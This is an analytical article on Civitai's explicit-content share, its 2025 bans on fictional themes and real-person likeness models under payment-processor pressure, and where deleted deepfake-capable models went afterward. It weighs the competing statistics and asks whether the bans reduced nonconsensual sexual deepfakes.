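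### Was less than 20% of Civitai explicit?

In December 2023 Civitai told VentureBeat that "less than 20% of the posted content" was "what we would consider 'PG-13' or above". It was responding to a June figure of 60%, based on 50,000 images, in 404 Media's reporting. Alongside Maier's claim, 404 Media reported that one user, complaining that week about OctoML's filter, put the share at 90%.

Civitai rates images PG, PG-13, R, X or XXX. PG-13 includes revealing clothes and light gore, R includes partial nudity, and X includes graphic nudity. Wagner and Cetinic counted every publicly posted image rated above PG, the same threshold the company used. They found 370,372 such images out of 661,746 (56%) for December 2023 and just over 50% for June, so 404 Media's figure was rather high for its month and the company's was far too low for December.

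Other ways of counting give very different answers:

| What is counted | Period | Threshold | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Posted content" | December 2023 | PG-13 or above | Under 20% | Company, in VentureBeat |
| Images posted that month | December 2023 | PG-13 or above | 56% | Wagner and Cetinic |
| Images posted that month | December 2024 | PG-13 or above | 80% | Wagner and Cetinic |
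| All images posted | November 2022 to December 2024 | PG-13 or above | 76% | Wagner and Cetinic |
| Bounties | October 2023 to January 2025 | An example image rated R or above | 43% | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai | Up to December 2024 | Sexual purpose clear from the name | 4% | Hawkins and colleagues |

Counting models by their names can make Civitai appear to host little sexual content. A landscape LoRA that nobody uses counts as one model, and so does a neutrally named checkpoint that people use to make thousands of explicit images. Counting images measures what users made and chose to show. Users posted 27,000 images in January 2023 and 5.5 million in December 2024, so the total for the whole period mostly reflects its last months, when the explicit share was highest.

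Civitai's number was probably wrong on any ordinary reading of its words. The company may have been counting models or all the images people generated, but its statement referred to posted content. Users were generating 3 million images a day on the site that December but posting only about 21,000, and no outsider could see the rest. Civitai may also have changed the ratings of old images before Wagner and Cetinic collected them, but to reconcile the figures, it would have had to raise nearly two-thirds of that month's higher-rated images from PG afterwards, which is unlikely.

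Critics can also overstate their case. In a 2025 headline, 404 Media called the site mostly porn, but an 80% share above PG doesn't establish that, since it includes swimsuits and sword fights. Automated classifiers also tend to rate pictures of women as more explicit than comparable pictures of men, and Wagner and Cetinic estimated that women outnumbered men on Civitai by six to one. Ghosh and colleagues found that Civitai rated bounty images more strictly than OpenAI's moderation software did. The pornographic share was therefore below 80%, but the monthly totals are not enough to work out how far below.

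None of these percentages measures abuse. Most explicit images on Civitai may well have shown invented people, and a clothed picture of a real person can be a step towards a sexual one.

### Can a host separate a model from its use?

Civitai's old policy distinguished a model from the pictures people made with it. A model of a real person could stay if the sample images on its page were innocent. Hawkins and colleagues called this a loophole, because creators could hint at a sexual use in the description and still comply. One creator wrote that a model of an adult performer leaned towards explicit results because of the pictures used to train it.

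There is a serious case for distinguishing a likeness model from the images people make with it. A LoRA of an actor can produce a birthday card or a satirical poster, and the file alone doesn't determine which picture a user will make. People also faked nude photographs with Photoshop long before Stable Diffusion existed, and few would hold Adobe responsible for each one. Unlike Photoshop, however, a likeness model reproduces one particular person, whose permission its maker could have asked for.

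Civitai had already accepted that it could judge some models by their purpose. Hawkins and colleagues cite a report to Thorn in which the company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for sexual images of children and was removing five to ten models a month. They found no models on Civitai designed to produce photorealistic images of minors. A small company could evidently enforce such a rule. This does not mean Civitai should have treated adults' likenesses in the same way, since sexual images of children have no legitimate use and portraits of actors have many.

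The company's position was weaker where it did more than store files. It offered bounties and tips, and ran a leaderboard for the creators of celebrity models. Wagner and Cetinic accept that Civitai is not responsible for the technology's existence, but argue that features like these normalized likeness models and rewarded people for making them. The leaderboard also makes it hard for Civitai to describe itself as a passive host, even if most creators of celebrity models never intended any harm.

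Hugging Face offers an imperfect comparison. Its policy forbade publishing content without the explicit consent of the people represented, and Hawkins and colleagues found only 197 likeness models in their hand-checked sample from the site, against 1,884 from Civitai. The stricter rule may explain some of the difference, but Hugging Face also had a more technical audience and no comparable community of image-making hobbyists. None of the 197 models mentioned consent, so Hugging Face was not enforcing its rule consistently. It later received thousands of models that Civitai had banned, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

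Much of the disagreement is about how often people used likeness models for abuse, which nobody has measured. A download count doesn't show how many people downloaded a file or what they did with it. One collector might save hundreds of models and never open them, while someone else downloads one and makes thousands of sexual images of an ex-girlfriend. Those images would be on a private computer or in a closed chat group, where neither Civitai nor a researcher would see them.

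Hawkins and colleagues proposed a rule that would work without such a measurement. A platform could require evidence of consent from the person depicted before it hosts a model of them. This would have removed most of Civitai's likeness models, including harmless ones, because few fan artists can get a film star's consent. The researchers checked roughly 2,080 models by hand and saw no suggestion that anyone had asked for consent.

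## The users' case and what the bans changed

The consent rule that Hawkins and colleagues proposed would not affect pictures of invented people, because there is nobody to ask. Most of the themes that Civitai banned in April 2025 came up in such pictures. Users who objected to the April bans made a different argument from users who objected a month later, when the company banned likenesses of real people.

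### Objections to the bans on fictional themes

The case against the April rules is that they ban images that have no victim. A scene of incest between two invented adults, or of an invented hypnotist at work, exposes no real person, and people who dislike such images can filter them out. Bookshops can also take card payments for Sophocles' play about incest. The ban on self-harm could also affect an artist who wanted to draw their own past.

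Civitai's bans on themes such as diapers and hypnosis did little to protect anyone from deepfakes. Models of sexual acts may be trained on images of performers who never consented, and users could combine them with likeness models, but both concerns apply at least as much to the ordinary sexual content that Civitai kept.

Users could also object to who had set the limits. A legislature debates a law in public and has to define what it forbids, and a court can strike the law down. The processor made its demands in private, and users learned of them only from Civitai's summaries. The First Amendment would probably stop Congress from banning many of the pictures on the April list, but it does not bind a card company.

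A payment company can answer that it is free to choose its customers and that it shares the legal risk when one of them causes harm. Model developers also restrict what people make. Stability AI's ban on explicit output, which Civitai began applying in July 2025, was unrelated to card payments. Since late October 2026, according to Releasebot, civitai.red has also put an "SFW only" badge on base models whose licences prohibit mature content. A user who dislikes one developer's licence can switch to another model, but a website has far fewer ways to replace Visa and Mastercard, so a refusal by the card system works much more like a law.

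People who condemned the likeness models could share this worry. In July 2025, pressure from payment companies led Itch.io to hide much of its adult catalogue from search. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* accepted that people had used Civitai's models to cause harm but objected that serious art was now suffering too. Naomi Clark, the chair of NYU Game Center, told the outlet that such demands created an "extralegal mess with no accountability or transparency".

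### Objections to the real-person ban

Likeness models can hurt the people they depict, so users had to argue that the May ban was too broad, and they had a good case. Civitai applied it to any depiction of a real person "regardless of context or rating". Two of the deleted models that 404 Media later traced depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to mock. As worded, the ban also covered a LoRA that someone had trained on their own face, even though the person depicted had consented.

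Users had long argued that the site was the wrong target. GYIBB's *Civitai Review (2026)*, which compiles online comments, quotes people on the forum Hacker News who said Civitai was only hosting legal checkpoints and compared blaming it to blaming YouTube or GitHub for misuse. That comparison applies better to a checkpoint than to a LoRA named after one actress.

A narrower ban would have required Civitai to determine which caricatures were satire and which uploaders were the people depicted in their models. The company was small and had a week to satisfy its prospective payment partners, so it was very unlikely to build an identity check in that time.

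Users have a stronger complaint about what happened afterwards. In May 2025, Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent. Its November 2026 release notes describe moving stickers and a team game played with hats, but don't mention consent verification.

### What creators lost

The bans directly cut the income of people who made likeness models. Creators who had never made one probably lost money too, because Civitai funds its monthly creator pool from the previous month's revenue. In a hypothetical $10,000 pool, a creator who had banked 1% of the Buzz would receive $100. If revenue halved, the same 1% would bring in $50, even if the creator's models stayed just as popular. Creators also needed a membership to bank Buzz, and after May 22 nobody could start one by card, so newcomers found it harder to join the pool.

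One creator tried to measure the loss of audience for their sliders, which are LoRAs that turn a single quality, such as dramatic lighting, up or down. In *Peaks, Policies, and Patterns*, an article posted on Civitai, the creator added up the images people generated each day with all of these sliders, leaving out checkpoints. The total peaked at about 245,739 on April 24, 2025, declined clearly from May 8 and settled at around 180,638 by early June. The article calls this a 20% reduction, but the two figures differ by 26%. It also reports that the daily average fell by about 45,000 over the following weeks, or 18% of the peak, which may be the source of the 20% figure.

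Both percentages probably overstate the change because their baseline is the creator's best day ever, and almost any later period would show a decline from that.

None of the sliders broke a rule. The creator believed that Civitai's new filters were hiding them, and the timing partly supports this. By May 8 the April rules were in place, but Civitai had not yet banned depictions of real people or lost card payments, so neither can have started the decline. Both happened two weeks later, before the count settled, and either could have deepened the decline, though customers who had stocked up on Buzz could keep spending it for a while. Some people had also moved to rival sites. And because a slider works only with the model family it was trained for, its use drops when people switch to a newer one.

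One creator's totals are not enough to separate these causes, but Civitai's records might be. If people who used only free Buzz cut back as much as paying customers, the loss of card payments would be an unlikely explanation. Civitai has not published such a comparison.

The same creator's follow-up, *Beyond the Peak* (2025), covers the whole site but counts only the images that people published. These fell from 6.15 million in March to 5.50 million in June, a drop of about 8% in the daily average. Wagner and Cetinic also counted 5.5 million images for December 2024, so if the two counts are comparable, the fall only reversed the growth of early 2025. The follow-up also reports that the first four days of July were 12% below the average for the same days in the previous four months. It rejects a seasonal lull as the explanation, but its data went back only nine months and included no earlier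 summer for comparison.

In the follow-up, the creator also complained that Civitai was removing or hiding models without notice or explanation, and that its page for company updates was almost empty. Some creators had started hosting their models elsewhere and were using Civitai as a portfolio. Civitai only began telling people which rule they had broken more than a year later.

There is very little evidence of how users received the April 2026 split. GYIBB says "hobbyist commenters" saw it as an improvement, but this seems to rest on one YouTube video with 4,841 views, whose title calls the divided site "actually better", and on the comments below it. Some viewers thought the split would help Civitai avoid the trouble that age checks had caused elsewhere. One view was that civitai.red would keep the whole site running. People who watch a hobbyist's video about Civitai have mostly stayed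 with the site, and the users with the most reason to resent the split may already have left.

### Where the deleted models went

Users began organising an archive on the chat service Discord in early May 2025, when Civitai first indicated that payment pressure would change its rules. The work sped up after the company announced the real-person ban. Some people save models for reasons other than abuse. Creators sometimes delete their own work, leaving users without access to it, and commenters had suggested decentralised copies for that reason. But the models the archivists were now saving were mostly of female celebrities.

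Civitai removed models faster than the archivists had expected. By May 27 their server had over 100 members, one of whom told 404 Media that "many thousands" of models could no longer be backed up. In a Telegram channel devoted to sexual deepfakes, users urged each other to save what they could and complained that models had already disappeared. One prolific maker of such images said the removals "really affect me". 404 Media still expected the effect to be short-lived, because the original creators had their files and could upload them to other sites.

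In July, 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic had given its reporter a spreadsheet of at least 50,000 real-person models that Civitai had deleted, with each model's name, old address and hash. A hash is a code that software computes from a file's contents, so renaming the file doesn't change it. That mattered because the uploaders had used names such as "Test model" and kept the real names in an index on another website. The reporter searched that index for entries from the spreadsheet and followed them to the copies.

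About one deleted model in ten had therefore reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. This is probably a low estimate of what survived, because it covers a single site at a time when people were still uploading. It also leaves out copies on private computers, which were unaffected by the deletions from Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 14.9 million downloads of the site's celebrity models before the ban. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, a tenth of the files could have met much more than a tenth of the demand.

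The other nine-tenths may have been lost, saved privately or posted somewhere else, so the ratio cannot show whether or by how much the ban reduced abuse. It does suggest that the models became harder to find. Searching Civitai for an actress's name had brought up a page with sample pictures, but the same search on Hugging Face would not have turned up these copies.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. The outlet read the company's policy as forbidding sexual content made without consent but not likeness models themselves, a narrower reading than Hawkins and colleagues gave. More than a week later the models were still up, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer's reporters found dozens of others whose file names openly described a pornographic purpose, and one meant for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness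 of an actress. These clearly broke the policy. A spokeswoman, Brigitte Tousignant, invited people to report such content. By July 24, Hugging Face had removed some but not all of the models on a list Transformer sent it, and had not banned the accounts that uploaded most of them.

Many creators had moved to Tensor.Art, which offered a tool for importing models directly from Civitai. After about seven weeks, on July 11, 2025, Tensor.Art announced that it would "temporarily" restrict explicit content and depictions of celebrities within 72 hours, and it switched off the import tool. According to 404 Media, it blamed requirements from card organisations and regulators, and said the controversy over real people on Civitai had reached it through that tool. Payment companies could thus put pressure on one commercial site after another, but they had less influence over the archivists, who were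 giving the files away.

MIT Technology Review reported in January 2026 that many of the files people had requested through bounties before the ban were still available on Civitai. Bounty winners did not have to publish their results in the main catalogue, so Civitai may have missed these files when it deleted likeness models there. Ghosh and colleagues confirmed only 323 bounties for real people, far fewer than the 50,000 deleted models. But each bounty was a request for a particular person, and Civitai had its own record of it.

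### Whether abuse fell

Nobody counted the sexual deepfakes made with Civitai's models before or after the ban. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people had been making them. After the ban, sixty might have kept using files they had already saved, twenty might have found the archive, ten might have switched to another tool and ten might have given up. Every likeness model would be gone from Civitai's catalogue, but the number of people making deepfakes would have fallen by only a tenth. The real share who gave up could be much larger, since casual users are the least likely to search for an archive.

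The complaints on Telegram are the best evidence that the ban hindered abusers, but they come from its first days. Later reports describe substitutes. Open Measures, a group that tracks harmful content online, reported in *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* that some users were learning to make sexual deepfakes in private as the legal consequences of sharing them grew. Others could use "nudifier" services, which produce a fake nude from a single photograph, with no need for a likeness model. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* called these services "as entrenched as ever" in 2025. MrDeepFakes, a large site for sharing sexual deepfakes, also closed that year, so a measured fall in the circulation of such deepfakes would have been hard to attribute to Civitai's ban.

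The ban probably reduced casual access to likeness models, and it ended Civitai's part in promoting them. It did much less to protect private individuals, such as classmates, because few people would have made a LoRA of them anyway. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face and found that seven produced fake nudes without users having to get around safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). The findings drew scrutiny from regulators in the EU and Britain. Editing tools start from a photograph of the victim, so they would still work if every likeness model were removed from the internet.
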